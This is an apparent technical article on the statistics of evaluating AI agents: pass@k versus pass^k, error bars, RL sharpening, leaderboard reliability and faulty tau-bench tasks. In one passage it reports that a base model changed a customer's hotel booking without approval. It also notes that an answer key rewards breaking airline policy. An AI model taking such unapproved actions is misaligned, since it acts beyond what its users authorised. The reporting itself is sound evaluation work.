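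Suppose a model has p = 0.5 on three tasks, 0.1 on a fourth and 0 on a fifth. One training recipe raises the first three to 0.9 and lowers the fourth to 0. Another leaves the first four unchanged and raises the fifth to 0.5.

| Model | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| After sharpening | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| After learning the fifth task | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

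The first recipe scores higher on average success and pass^4, and the second scores higher on pass@4. The second is harder to achieve, because at p = 0 the model never produces a success to reward. One solution is to start with easier tasks. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSER*, train one model to write practice questions that help another improve. Another solution is to provide outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a recipe that uses pass@k to find problems at the limit of a model's ability, adds a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families.

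### The debate over reasoning models

The argument about what reinforcement learning adds began with models trained to reason in areas such as mathematics. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that the base models, meaning the same models before this training, could already produce all of the trained models' correct lines of reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but with many attempts the base models caught up and solved some problems that the trained ones no longer could. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) instead found that the trained versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a wide lead over the base versions up to k = 16. This is weak evidence against Yue and colleagues, because a base model's rarest successes only show up at much larger k, though some successes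 at very large k are lucky guesses. A 2026 survey, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, still described the limits of base models as "largely unbreached".

### Qwen3.8-27B before and after training

The Thinkingbox benchmark allows a similar comparison for customer-service agents. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 187 tasks from outside the benchmark. They chose these tasks by running the base model on a larger pool and leaving out those it seemed to pass less than 8% or at least 90% of the time.

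After 50 training steps, the model's average success on the benchmark had risen from 51.7% to 60.8%. The base model usually changed the hotel booking from Kundu and Milletarì's *ThinkingBox* without approval, but the trained model left the booking and its payments unchanged in all 20 attempts.

Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions task by task in each of the benchmark's five scenarios.

| Scenario | Tasks | Average before | Average after | Improved | Worsened | Unchanged |
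| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking support | 104 | 0.479 | 0.624 | 69 | 28 | 7 |
| Hotel booking | 104 | 0.534 | 0.627 | 62 | 24 | 18 |
| Consulting support | 101 | 0.457 | 0.545 | 57 | 30 | 14 |
| Car insurance | 100 | 0.479 | 0.565 | 58 | 28 | 14 |
| Retail | 98 | 0.640 | 0.679 | 45 | 16 | 37 |

In total, the model passed more trials than before on 291 tasks and fewer on 126. Training may not have harmed all 126, because a task whose p stayed at 0.5 would appear to worsen 44% of the time. Milletarì and Kundu also tested each task separately and found 164 significant changes, but their test is too lenient when a model passes all 20 trials or none. For example, it counts a rise from 16 passes to 20 as significant, but if p had not changed, the four failures would all come before training or all come after it about 11% of the time.

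Sharpening shows most clearly in how the tasks moved between three groups. The "after" figures combine the number of always-passed tasks from *ThinkingBox* with the number passed at least once from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the training release.

| Result over 20 trials | Tasks before | Tasks after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never passed | 54 | 61 |
| Mixed results | 415 | 339 |
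| Always passed | 38 | 107 |

The share of tasks passed in all 20 runs (the unbiased pass^20) rose from 7.5% to 21.1%, while pass@20 fell slightly, from 89.4% to 88.0%. Both versions failed all 20 runs on 35 tasks. The trained model passed 19 tasks at least once that the base model never passed, but it never passed 26 tasks that the base model had passed at least once.

These changes also affect how the model ranks. The trained version has a higher average than GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run on more than twice as many tasks, and the trained version is behind both Kimi-K3 and its own base model on pass@20.

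### Two kinds of error bar

Milletarì and Kundu report a significant improvement in average success, no established difference at pass@5 or pass@20, and higher point estimates for pass^5 and pass^20. The error bars behind these results are not all of the same kind.

They report gains in average success of 0.145 ± 0.012 in banking and 0.039 ± 0.008 in retail. These errors are about the size expected from trial noise alone, the error from running each task only 20 times. Their 95% intervals for the changes in pass@5 and pass@20 also include task noise, the error from testing only these 507 tasks out of all the tasks one might care about. Because including task noise widens the intervals, a gain in pass@5 or pass@20 can fail to reach significance even if it is as large as a significant gain in average success.

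The changes in average success and pass@20 still differ after a rough allowance for task noise in both. Average success rose by 9.1 percentage points, about four times its estimated standard error of 2.3 points. That estimate is probably too high, because it treats the two versions as if they had attempted separate sets of tasks, when they attempted the same ones. Pass@20 changed by −1.4 points, with 19 tasks gained and 26 lost, and the 95% interval for the change is about −4.0 to 1.2 points. A rise in pass@20 close to the rise in average success is therefore very unlikely.

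The increase in always-passed tasks is also much larger than chance would explain. Even if none of the original 38 were among the later 107, there would be 107 gains and 38 losses.

This supports the sharpening explanation for this recipe, but the recipe also made that result more likely. Li and colleagues removed the hardest training tasks, and the base model's pass@20 had little room to rise because it was already close to 90%. The test tasks were also fairly similar to the training tasks. According to PyTorchKR, the project's code repository describes the test tasks as new tasks from the same kinds of workflow, although Microsoft's post presents the benchmark as a test outside the training domains.

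Li and colleagues also trained two other models. Average success rose from 32.9% to 53.2% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 5.7% to 13.3% for Qwen3.5-9B. They published only averages for the trained versions, and averages don't show whether the gains came from sharpening or from newly solvable tasks.

### Varying the number of attempts and the rounds of tool use

An agent may fail a task because it gets too few attempts or because each attempt is too short. For example, it may have to look up who directed a film before it can find the director's nationality. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use at most T rounds of tool calls.

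The experiment used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the base model, one trained with GRPO on 200 questions, and one trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate a worked example for each of the same questions. The agent's only tool was a search that returned one of ten paragraphs.

The test had 100 mathematics problems, 100 comparison questions and 100 bridge questions. The mathematics problems allowed no searches and were not part of the training. Comparison questions needed facts about two things named in the question. Bridge questions, like the one about the director, needed a second search based on the result of the first. The researchers ran every version 64 times on each question at each limit on tool use. The table gives the results in percent, with up to five rounds for comparison and bridge questions.

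| Questions | Score | Base | Reinforcement learning | Supervised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Average success | 42.5 | 43.3 | 42.7 |
| Mathematics | pass@64 | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Comparison | Average success | 18.6 | 27.8 | 39.8 |
| Comparison | pass@64 | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Bridge | Average success | 36.3 | 33.5 | 27.4 |
| Bridge | pass@64 | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On bridge questions, reinforcement learning slightly lowered average success and raised pass@64, which is the opposite of sharpening. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training widened what the agent could do on tasks that need several dependent steps, but not in mathematics.

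The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The trained model solved five bridge questions that the base model never did, and never solved one that the base model did. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The counts for comparison questions were the same, although the paper calls that expansion "small" and the one on bridge questions "substantial". A version saved 150 training steps earlier scored 78% on bridge questions, only one point above the base model.

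The difference between the two training methods is better supported. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the supervised model didn't, and missed only one that the supervised model solved. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. A likely reason is that supervised training made the model's searches less varied. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the base model tried an average of 40 different sequences of searches and the reinforcement-learning model 46, but the supervised model tried only 15.

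The limit on tool use also affects the ranking. With two rounds instead of five, the base model averages 31.6% on comparison questions, slightly above the reinforcement-learning version's 29.9%. The base model does much worse with five rounds, perhaps because it keeps searching when it could answer. Much of the reinforcement-learning version's lead at five rounds comes from avoiding this drop. Zhai and colleagues prove that PASS@(k,T) can't fall as the round limit T rises, but the proof assumes that a successful short attempt would go the same way under a higher limit.

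### From pass@k to ability

Zhai and colleagues define an expansion of capability as solving a problem that the base model couldn't solve with any number of attempts. Sixty-four failures in a row can't show that the base model would never succeed, because even a model with p = 0.01 would fail 64 times in a row more often than not. Their own explanation is that training shifted probability among strategies the base model already had. On the five newly solved questions, the base model usually found the right first paragraph but didn't use it correctly for the second search. Its p on those questions may have been very low but not zero.

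If we take the definition literally, training can add almost nothing to the set of tasks a model can solve. At temperatures above 0, a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve nearly every task. It is therefore only useful to ask whether a model "can" solve a task within a limited number of attempts, and the answer depends on the limit.

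A model may have learned something new even if its pass@20 is flat. If its chance of success on a task rises from 0.25 to 1, pass@20 rises only from 0.997 to 1. But if an agent used to follow the approval rule a quarter of the time, perhaps by luck, and now always follows it, it has arguably learned the rule.

At the low end of success rates, a model could improve from p = 0.0001 to p = 0.01 and still most likely fail all 20 trials. But the chance that a group of eight training attempts includes a pass would rise from 0.08% to 7.7%. The task would then start to provide a training signal, and further training could raise p much more. Someone who stopped training because pass@20 was flat would miss these gains.

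Milletarì and Kundu point out that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model and "neither predicts nor bounds" performance after training. For example, when Zhai and colleagues had the agent answer comparison questions without searching, the base model's pass@64 was 6%. A single attempt succeeded 8.3% of the time after reinforcement learning and 26.7% of the time after supervised training.

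I doubt the trained models had learned many new facts, though. The prompt told the agent to search, and comparison questions often have only two plausible answers, so a model that became more willing to answer without searching would get many of them right. The base model might have done much better with a different prompt. A change of habit can therefore raise pass@k, which can also stay flat when a model gains a new ability.

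A more direct test for Qwen3.8-27B would be to run the base model several hundred more times, with more than one prompt, on the 19 tasks that only the trained version passed. If the base model passed most of them occasionally, training had probably just made existing behaviour more frequent. If it kept failing, reading the trained model's conversations could show whether the trained model was doing something the base model never tried.

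## How much of a ranking is noise from few tasks and few runs

On τ-bench's airline tasks, self-reflection beat IRMA by 12 points on pass@5 and lost to it by 10 points on pass^5. Both gaps come from 50 tasks with five trials each. Another five trials, or another 50 tasks of the same kind, would have given somewhat different scores. Whether such gaps could be noise depends on the standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimated score. In large samples, an estimate is more than two standard errors from the true value only about 5% of the time.

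### The variance of average success

Each trial of a single task scores 1 with success probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The mean of n independent trials, c/n, has variance p(1 − p)/n, which is the trial noise for that task.

Now suppose that the M tasks are random draws from a large population of similar tasks. Then p varies from draw to draw as well. Write v for the spread, the variance of p across tasks, and q for the mean of p(1 − p). By the law of total variance, c/n for a randomly drawn task has variance v + q/n, and averaging over M independent tasks divides this by M:

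variance of average success = (v + q/n) / M.

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Running more trials shrinks only the q/n term. The v term is noise from the choice of tasks, and only adding more tasks reduces it.

If a is the average success, then q, the mean of p(1 − p), equals a − (a² + v), so v + q = a(1 − a). With one trial per task, the variance is a(1 − a)/M however the successes are distributed across tasks. Repeating trials helps some agents far more than others. The agent that passes every task half the time has v = 0, so adding trials shrinks the error toward zero. Running more trials adds no information about the agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, because its q is 0.

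Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case between these extremes, with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, so v is 1/12 and q is 1/6. Compared with one trial per task, two cut the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths. No number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds. With 50 such tasks and four trials each, the standard error is 0.050. Running 200 tasks once each takes the same number of trials and gives 0.035. New tasks take more work than new trials, though, because someone has to write and check them, and a single trial per task can't measure pass@k or pass^k for any k above 1.

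### The benchmark's own tasks or tasks in general

A developer who has changed a prompt may only want to know whether the new version does better on the same 50 tasks. The right variance is then q/(nM), without v, and running more trials can make it arbitrarily small. A company that wants to predict how an agent will do with its own customers has to include v, because even knowing p exactly on 50 tasks would leave it uncertain on others. Most claims that one method is better than another also extend beyond the tasks tested.

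The wider error assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this is a modelling assumption, and that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The designers of τ-bench wrote the tasks by hand and chose them carefully, so the assumption is only roughly true. Tasks can also be related. If six airline tasks depend on the same baggage rule, an agent that misreads the rule fails all six, and the six results provide little more information than one would. Miller found that on a reading test in which many questions share a passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

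A common mistake is to treat every trial as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate it with an artificial benchmark of 20 tasks and 20 trials each, with each task's success probability p drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average success was 0.4825. Pooling the 400 results as if they were independent tasks gave a standard error of 0.025. The correct standard error for the wider population of tasks was 0.073, nearly three times as large, because there were only 20 tasks. For the fixed benchmark, where only trial noise counts, it was 0.020, so the pooled figure was wrong there too. With more trials per task, the pooled error keeps shrinking towards zero, while the correct error for the wider population levels off.

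### The variance of pass@k and pass^k

The standard estimate of pass^k averages over all groups of k trials out of n. Two such groups usually share some trials, so their results aren't independent. If they share r trials, they contain 2k − r different trials between them, and all of these pass with probability p^(2k−r). For two groups with no trial in common, the probability would be p^(2k). Milletarì and Kundu weight the difference by how often each overlap occurs, which gives the exact variance for one task:

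Σ w_r [p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)], for r = 1 to k,

where w_r = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k).

The formula for pass@k has 1 − p in place of p, because the chance of at least one pass is 1 minus the chance that every trial fails.

When n = k, there is only one group, so each task contributes either 0 or 1 and the sum reduces to p^k(1 − p^k). This is largest when p^k is 0.5, which for k = 5 means p = 0.87. For pass@5, the noisiest tasks have p = 0.13. The table gives the standard error from trial noise on a single task with five trials.

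| p | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.003 | 0.49 |

A benchmark full of tasks that an agent nearly always passes therefore gives a precise pass@5 and a noisy pass^5. Running 20 trials instead of five reduces the error in pass^5 at p = 0.9 from 0.49 to 0.23. This is slightly better than the halving expected from four times as many trials, because the estimate also uses groups that mix old and new trials.

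In practice p is unknown, so evaluators use the observed pass rate, c/n, instead. When a task has no passes or only passes, this makes the estimated error zero, even though p may not be exactly 0 or 1. IRMA passed either none or all of its trials on 34 of the 50 airline tasks, so its estimated trial noise would be zero on all 34.

A score meant to describe the wider population of tasks also has noise from the variance of p^k across tasks. This variance equals pass^(2k) − (pass^k)², so separating task noise from trial noise takes 2k trials per task. The combined noise is easier to estimate. With n = k trials per task, the score s is the share of the M tasks in which every trial succeeded, and its variance is s(1 − s)/M.

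Milletarì and Kundu cite two anonymous submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027 that also analyse the sampling error of these scores. One has the title *Are agent reliability rankings real?*

### Standard errors for the airline table

Mishra and colleagues reported pass^1 to pass^5 for each method without standard errors, but we can calculate them from the published values. The spread v, calculated earlier, is 0.164 for IRMA and 0.113 for self-reflection. Since pass^2 = a² + v, q equals a − pass^2, which is 0.084 for IRMA and 0.134 for self-reflection.

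IRMA's standard error over the task population is the square root of (0.164 + 0.084/5)/50, or 0.060. Self-reflection's is 0.053. Unlimited trials of the same tasks would reduce these only to 0.057 and 0.048. Treating the 250 trials as separate tasks would give 0.031 for both.

If the two methods' errors are independent, the variance of the gap between them is the sum of their variances. The table shows the results in percentage points. In the first three rows, a positive gap favors IRMA. The last row shows the share of tasks with both passed and failed runs, which equals pass@5 − pass^5.

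| Score | IRMA minus self-reflection | Standard error, IRMA | Standard error, self-reflection | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average success | +0.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 0.05 |
| pass@5 | −12 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| pass^5 | +10 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Tasks with mixed results | −22 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 2.3 |

Two equally good methods would show a gap of at least 1.3 standard errors about one time in five, and at least 1.2 about one time in four, so this test doesn't establish either of the gaps that make up the reversal. There is stronger evidence that IRMA gives more consistent results. It had mixed results on 16 tasks, compared with 27 for self-reflection, a gap of 2.3 standard errors.

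IRMA and function calling show the same pattern more clearly on the retail tasks. Function calling leads on pass@5 by 2.0 standard errors, and IRMA leads on pass^5 by 1.9. IRMA passed some runs and failed others on 48 of the 115 tasks, compared with 72 for function calling, a gap of 3.2 standard errors. So IRMA very probably has the larger share of tasks that always end the same way, but it's less certain which method would lead on either score in a new set of tasks.

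Only trial noise matters for judging whether IRMA is more consistent on these particular 50 tasks. Five trials are too few to estimate that noise for pass^5 but enough for pass^2, where IRMA leads by 5.4 points. The standard error of this lead from trial noise alone is 3.0 points, so the lead is 1.8 standard errors on these tasks. Including task noise raises the standard error to 8.3 points, so the lead is 0.65 standard errors for airline requests in general.

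### Comparing methods task by task

Both methods attempted the same tasks, and the calculation above ignores this. If the 50 tasks happened to be unusually hard, both scores would be too low and the gap between them might be about right. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one method's result from the other's on each task and computing the standard error of those differences. The same figure follows from the two separate standard errors, SE₁ and SE₂, and the correlation between the methods' results across tasks:

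√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × correlation × SE₁ × SE₂).

If two methods' scores have equal standard errors, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of the gap. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.) Pairing reduces only task noise, because each method's trial noise is independent of the other's. Extra trials therefore become more worthwhile once pairing has removed much of the task noise. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing can let an evaluation detect differences several times smaller.

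Mishra and colleagues' tables don't include results by task, so the correlation between IRMA's and self-reflection's results across tasks is unknown. At a correlation of 0.5, the gaps would be 1.8 standard errors for pass@5 and 1.6 for pass^5. The gaps would reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors at a correlation of 0.57 for pass@5 and 0.65 for pass^5.

McNemar's test compares two methods using their per-task results. It excludes the tasks on which both methods got the same result and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies the test to whether an agent passed a task on every run.

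Self-reflection's lead of six airline tasks on pass@5 could come from many different splits of the tasks that only one method solved. If self-reflection solved six tasks that IRMA missed and IRMA solved none that self-reflection missed, a split this uneven would occur by chance 3.1% of the time. The figure rises to 7.0% for a seven-to-one split and higher still for eight to two. On pass^5, IRMA leads by 15 tasks to 10. Even the most favorable split, five to none, would occur by chance 6.25% of the time, so no per-task data could bring this lead below the usual 5% threshold on this test.

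McNemar's test uses only whether a task passed in every run, so it does not count an improvement from one pass to four in five runs. To capture such changes, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks tasks by how much their number of passes changed and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses.

### Why small benchmarks need other intervals

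The five-to-none split also shows how ordinary standard errors can mislead. The mean difference over 50 tasks would be 0.10, with a paired standard error of 0.043, so the gap would be 2.3 standard errors. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a gap at least that large is about 2%, but the exact calculation gives 6.25%. The normal approximation is poor here because the total depends on only five tasks.

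Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this is a general fault of error bars based on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. They consider such error bars appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but found them usually far too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred. They recommend other methods for these smaller benchmarks, both Bayesian and non-Bayesian. Miller recommends the CLT for any test with many questions, so the two papers disagree mainly about tests of τ-bench's size.

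The problem is worst when a score is close to 0 or 1, as pass^k often is. With gpt-4o-mini, function calling passed all five trials on one of the 50 airline tasks. The usual formula gives a 95% interval from −2% to 6%, although a success rate can't be negative. An exact binomial interval runs from 0.05% to 10.7%. If an agent passed all five trials on none of the 50 tasks, the usual formula would give an interval of zero width, although the agent's true pass^5 could be as high as 7%.

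### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, measures trial noise directly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software and pass its tests. They combined three models with two kinds of code around the model and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs.

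Most papers run an agent only once, but each of these agents scored differently across its ten runs. The gap between the best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. It was widest for the model Devstral-2 at temperature 0, which scored from 60.6% to 66.6%. Setting the temperature to 0 made runs diverge later but didn't eliminate the variation.

In one case at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for the first 93 text fragments. Then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second found the right place and passed.

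Temperature 0 also changes the agent under test. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same surrounding code. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly for this reason and partly because it can turn trial noise into task noise. For example, suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every p becomes 0 or 1 and the spread v rises from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is as noisy as before, but averaging repeated runs no longer reduces the noise.

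The standard deviation between runs was typically about 1.5 points. Bjarnason and his co-authors calculated that, with this much variation, detecting a true improvement of two points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting an improvement of one point takes 36. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and a 5% significance threshold. They cover variation between runs on the same 500 tasks.

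By the variance formula, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies that q is about 0.11. For an agent that solves 34% of the tasks, v is then also about 0.11, so task noise adds a standard error of 1.5 points that more runs cannot reduce. For the gap between two such agents, the standard error from task noise is 2.1 points before pairing. Thirty-six runs could therefore establish a one-point gain on these 500 software problems and still leave it unclear whether the gain extends to others.

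On τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, single runs are noisier still. The estimates of q above imply a standard deviation between runs of 4.1 points for IRMA and 5.2 points for self-reflection. With only one run of each method, either could easily have come out well ahead on average success.

### When more tasks don't settle a leaderboard

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how much rankings on existing leaderboards would change with further testing. Their main data came from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks. They measured reliability as the share of score variance that comes from lasting differences between competitors, so a reliability of 1 means the ranking is free of noise.

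Rankings of complete agents, each a model with its surrounding code, were more reliable than rankings of the underlying models. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for agents and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. A model may do well with one set of surrounding code and badly with another, and most benchmarks on the leaderboard had results for only two or three such sets.

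More tasks can't solve this, because the same advantage from a particular pairing recurs on every task. Let S be the variance of the models' lasting differences, H the variance that comes from particular pairings of model and code, and h the number of kinds of code tested. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

S / (S + H/h),

which is below 1 unless H is zero. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of agents that use websites, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153, although that benchmark already has 300 tasks.

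Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped more, raising the projected reliability of model rankings across different kinds of agent work from 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would be enough for a reliability of 0.71 and would cost roughly $8,100, whereas running all nine in full cost more than $47,000.

The high figures for complete agents are consistent with the weak results for IRMA because reliability depends on how much the competitors differ. If agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard error of 5, reliability is 400/425, or 0.94. If the true scores differ by only about 3 points, reliability falls to 0.26 with the same noise. The leaderboard covers models of very different strength, while the four airline methods all use gpt-4o. Hardy and colleagues advise estimating reliability again whenever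 the group of competitors changes. Their analysis uses single pass-or-fail results, so it applies to average success and doesn't measure the reliability of rankings by pass@k or pass^k.

### Beyond the number of trials

More tasks also don't help with estimating pass@k when k is larger than n, a limit that Singh and Singh proved. With n trials per task, one can estimate only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, but pass@k also depends on the higher powers up to p^k. They give an example with two populations of tasks. In the first, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, p takes only a limited number of values, chosen so that the first 64 averages match those of the first population. The two populations therefore can't be told apart with 64 trials per task, but at large k, the chance that every try fails shrinks like 1/(k + 1) in the first and exponentially in the second.

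When there are also few tasks, sampling error widens the range further. Singh and Singh give a simple safe interval that allows for this. It takes the earlier bounds, f^(k/n) and f, and replaces the observed share f with the low end of an exact 95% interval in the first bound and the high end in the second.

IRMA failed all five trials on 19 of 50 airline tasks, which gives an exact interval of 25% to 53% for the share of such tasks. Its pass@10 could therefore be anywhere from 47% to 94%. Self-reflection failed all five trials on 13 tasks, so its range is 60% to 98%. Both ranges are much wider than the earlier ones, which ignored sampling error in the observed shares. Singh and Singh describe the interval as deliberately coarse, since it ignores how many tasks the agent passed once, twice and so on. Assuming a shape for the distribution of p would give a much narrower forecast, and they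 recommend labelling any such forecast as dependent on that assumption.

### Choosing k after seeing the results

On the airline tasks, IRMA's lead over self-reflection on pass^k grows from 0.4 points at k = 1 to 10 points at k = 5. Self-reflection's lead on pass@k grows from 4.6 points at k = 2 to 12 points at k = 5. Either method can therefore lead by at least 10 points on the same 500 trials, depending on which score is used.

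This freedom makes false discoveries more likely. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher tests the gap between them on both pass@5 and pass^5, using a 5% significance threshold. Given the correlation between the two scores in the airline data, the chance that at least one gap looks significant is about 9%. That chance grows as the researcher tries more values of k, more domains or more pairs of methods.

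One remedy is to choose the score in advance, as Yao and colleagues did for τ-bench with average success. Another is to correct for every possible comparison. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this across all pairs of models, including those a researcher might otherwise have left out. One of its options is Holm's procedure, which, for m comparisons, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.

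Comparing four methods in pairs on three scores gives 18 comparisons, so the largest gap has to reach about 3.0 standard errors to stand out from noise. In the retail results, IRMA's 19-point lead over self-reflection on pass^5 is large enough, at 3.3 standard errors. None of the other 17 retail gaps is large enough when calculated without pairing, and all the airline gaps fall well short.

### A rule for declaring a winner

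In *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, Hariri and colleagues propose two alternative tests for calling a winner. Either the two methods' credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals, must not overlap, or the gap must exceed a threshold fixed beforehand, such as 1.645 standard errors. The first test is much stricter. If both methods have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap is about 2.8 times its own standard error. A threshold of 1.645 would declare a winner between two equally good methods 10% of the time, because either could come out ahead. The paper's error bars also describe uncertainty about p on the questions tested, so a winner under either test is established only for those questions.

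A stricter rule follows from the errors worked out above. Before running anything, the evaluator chooses the score, the value of k and the population of tasks the claim covers. Every method then attempts the same tasks, at least k times each. The evaluator compares the methods task by task, using an interval suited to the number of tasks, and corrects for all the comparisons made. If the corrected interval for the gap includes zero, the methods are tied on that score, meaning that the data can't separate them, though one may still be much better than the other.

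An evaluator can also calculate beforehand whether a benchmark has enough tasks. Suppose the true gaps between IRMA and self-reflection equal the observed ones, 12 points on pass@5 and 10 on pass^5, with five trials per task. The airline domain has 50 tasks, but an 80% chance of detecting the gap without pairing would require about 230 for pass@5 and 290 for pass^5. If the two methods' results have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them task by task would reduce these requirements to about 120 and 150.

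## How faulty tasks, graders and simulated users distort each score

More tasks and trials reduce sampling noise, but they don't correct a wrong answer key or a simulated customer that omits a request it was supposed to make. How much such an error changes each score depends on whether it affects every run of a task or only some.

### Errors in every run and errors in some runs

If a task's answer key is wrong and every correct run fails, an agent that should pass every time gets 0 instead of 1 on average success, pass@k and pass^k. On a 50-task benchmark, this lowers each score by two percentage points. A faulty check that passes every run raises each score by the same amount for an agent that should fail every time. If all agents get the same result on the faulty task, it doesn't affect their ranking on any of the three scores.

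Random errors behave differently because each additional run is another chance for one to occur. Suppose the grader makes a mistake on 2% of runs, independently each time. If the agent can't do the task at all, the chance of at least one false pass in eight runs is 1 − 0.98⁸, so the measured pass@8 is about 15% instead of 0. If the agent does the task perfectly, the chance of no false fails in eight runs is 0.98⁸, so the measured pass^8 is about 85% instead of 100%.

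The task in the last row of the table doesn't specify which of two credit cards to use, so an agent that does everything else right passes half the time.

| Agent's true performance | Fault | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | Wrong key, every run fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 2% false fails | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Always wrong | 2% false passes | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
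| Always right | Key accepts one of two cards | 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

If the grader passes a share u of wrong runs and fails a share w of correct ones, an agent with success probability p has a measured probability of

u + (1 − u − w)p.

When the false-pass rate u and the false-fail rate w are small and the same for every task and method, these errors don't change how methods rank on average success, because they apply the same increasing linear function to every method's average. False fails alone multiply every method's pass^k by (1 − w)^k, so the pass^k ranking also stays the same. False passes alone multiply every method's 1 − pass@k by (1 − u)^k, which preserves the pass@k ranking.

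Grading errors can distort comparisons more when their rates differ between agents. Two perfect agents with false-fail rates of 1% and 3% would be two points apart on average success but 14 points apart on pass^8. The rates could differ because one agent rounds an amount that the grader expects to the cent, or because one has longer conversations, which give the simulated customer more chances to make a mistake.

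### The 24 faulty airline tasks

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited τ-bench's airline and retail tasks and released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. Rabanser and colleagues credit this audit with finding the errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

In one of these tasks, the answer key requires the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, and the customer wants neither. An agent can therefore pass only by breaking the policy, so a high pass@k on this task may show only that the agent breaks it occasionally.

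According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's curated set of 26 tasks leaves out tasks with faulty answer keys or descriptions. Some answer keys contain wrong passenger details or require cancellations that the policy forbids. Some descriptions are ambiguous, and others refer to past dates, which makes the requested action impossible. The highest accuracy any agent reaches on this set is 83.1%, compared with 58.8% on all 50 tasks, as reported in *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

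An agent that failed every run of the 24 faulty tasks could score at most 52% on the full set of 50. Each page lists 13 agents, with a mean accuracy of 44.4% on all 50 tasks and 62.0% on the 26 clean ones. If the pages list the same agents, those agents passed about 25% of their runs on the faulty tasks.

The pages also give a consistency figure for each agent's outcomes. This appears to be the share of tasks on which all of the agent's runs ended the same way, because every figure corresponds to a whole number of tasks. The mean is 0.52 for both the faulty and the sound tasks, so on average the agents had mixed results on about 48% of each. A task with mixed results counts towards pass@5 but not pass^5, so the faulty tasks do not lower every score by the same amount.

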